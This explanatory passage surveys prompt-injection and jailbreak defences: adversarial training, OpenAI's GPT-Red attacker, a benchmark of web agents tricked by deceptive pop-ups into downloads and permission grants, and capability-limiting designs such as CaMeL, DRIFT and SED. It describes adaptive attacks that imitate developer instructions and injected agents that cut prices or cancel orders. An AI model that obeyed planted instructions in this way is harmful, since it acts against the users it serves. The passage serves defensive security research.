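Training a model on examples of attacks looks more promising than adding a filter, because the model might learn to ignore planted instructions. Circuit Breakers does this for jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign do it for prompt injection. All three generate a varied collection of attacks, some from simple rules and some by optimisation, and train the model to respond safely to them. Their designers expected the trained model to resist attacks outside the collection too.

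The protection gained from training did not carry over to attacks designed against the trained models. Against MetaSecAlign, 2% of AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded, compared with 96% of those found by search. StruQ failed in every case the team tried, even though the attacker had to make the model output one particular phrase instead of the right answer. The successful texts often imitated the developer's own instructions. The models had apparently learned to recognise the training attacks without learning the general rule that instructions in data carry no authority.

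Adversarial training on images had shown the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* concludes that attacks on language models also need to be optimised inside the training loop, and that the training protects only against the kinds of attack that the optimiser searches. This is difficult because text has no attack method as efficient and reliable as projected gradient descent is for images.

OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, by having it play against other models that were learning to resist it. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red attacked an agent that ran a vending machine, cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI used what GPT-Red found to train GPT-5.6, which failed only 0.05% of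 the time on difficult tests of direct injection. Constantin's *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered GPT-Red too effective to release.

This is much closer to adversarial training than using a fixed collection of attacks. The failure rate is very low, but it is an average over the attacks in OpenAI's tests. If the same rate held for independent attempts by a real attacker, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The training also has to continue as new attacks are found. GPT-Red later discovered self-copying injections, and OpenAI had to add them to what future models would learn to resist.

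### Web agents and misleading pop-ups

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested agents that browse websites. Some agents saw only a screenshot, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. The researchers added a pop-up to copies of ten real websites. It looked like an ordinary notice, but its button led to a file download, a false login page or a page asking for permissions. The attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, typed something into the login form or granted the permission. The researchers checked this using the agents' actions and the site's records, not another language model's judgement.

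The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked but could not see its parameters. A language model used the defence's responses to rewrite the pop-up and adjust the page's appearance, with at most ten trials per page. These attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both types of agent, averaged over all the defences. The table shows results for agents that saw only screenshots, using the defences that had done best against the original pop-ups.

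| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.0% | Not tested |
| SnapGuard | Looks for suspicious features in the screenshot | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Shows the agent examples of cautious reasoning | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Checks each action against the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |

Most of the other defences made almost no difference even to the fixed attack. Several had stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an earlier benchmark, but those pop-ups stated their harmful purpose openly. SnapGuard did better, though nearly all its alarms came from a measure of the page's visual complexity rather than from recognising injections. In this it resembled the detector that caught altered digits by their black borders.

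Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attack fell from 91.5% to zero against screenshot agents and from 87.0% to zero against the others. But WARD raised false alarms on 38.9% and 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, respectively, up from 1.1% for both, because it had largely learned to flag pop-ups in general. These results are for the fixed pages, so they do not show how well the retrained detector would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

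The researchers developed all the attacks on one small open model with eight billion parameters. When they reused the attacks on two other open models, the average success rate was still between 84% and 95%. The study did not test larger commercial models, which may resist better.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The defences so far try to make the agent recognise or ignore planted text. Another approach restricts what the agent can do if the text fools the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the client named in some meeting notes.

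1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the client's address, fetch the report, send it.
2. A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools, so instructions hidden in the notes cannot make it do anything else.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of information came from. Before every action, it checks a policy, for example that the report may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

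For any planted text z, the design guarantees that

the agent's actions ⊆ the actions that the program and the policies allow

The program depends on the user's request, not on z, so planted text cannot add a step such as deleting the files. This guarantee has limits, as does that of a certified image defence. An attacker who can edit the notes can still supply a false address, and the report will go there unless a suitable policy blocks it. Planted text can also make a summary misleading, since a summary involves no forbidden action.

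This design makes the agent less flexible. If a user writes "do whatever this email asks", the first model cannot plan the steps without reading the email. Someone also has to write the policies, and users may have to approve actions that the policies do not settle. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

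The drawback can be much greater on other tasks. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) compared DRIFT, which also restricts an agent's tools and keeps untrusted text from steering its plan, with their own system, SED. The comparison used two sets of tasks, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash and static attacks.

| | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: ordinary tasks completed |
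|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.0% | 89.7% | 33.0% | 73.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.7% | 86.6% | 2.1% | 28.3% |
| SED | 0.4% | 89.7% | 0.5% | 73.3% |

DRIFT only slightly reduced the agent's ability to complete tasks on AgentDojo, but it prevented the agent from completing most of the AgentDyn tasks that it could otherwise do. A designer who tested only on AgentDojo would have thought the protection barely affected the agent's performance.

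SED appears to avoid the trade-off, but it protects the agent differently. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, SED writes a rule for avoiding the same mistake and adds it to the agent's instructions when a similar task comes up. SED thus automates reactive security, and it keeps lessons from all past attacks, as Barth and colleagues advised. Some attacks have to succeed before SED has any rules to add, unless the designer supplies rules in advance, and it writes no rule for an attack that the language model misses. An attacker might also try to poison the stored rules.

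SED adds instructions, which the model can disregard, and added instructions did badly in the 2025 re-test. Le and colleagues tested SED against adaptive jailbreaks, which succeeded 7.8% and 17.8% of the time, compared with 50% and 98% without a defence, but the attackers had a limited number of queries. The prompt-injection figures in the table come from static attacks. Two newer models in the study, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, resisted nearly all of these without any defence, so static attacks are now of little use for comparing defences.

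Many developers can limit an agent without a system as elaborate as CaMeL. Cline's agent only had to read problem reports and reply to them, but it could run any command on its machine, which the company concluded was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline said that any future agent of this kind would only be able to read, and it removed the shared temporary files from the process that publishes new versions. An agent that sorts problem reports is almost as useful with these restrictions. But an agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so its developer cannot remove either ability without making it much less useful.
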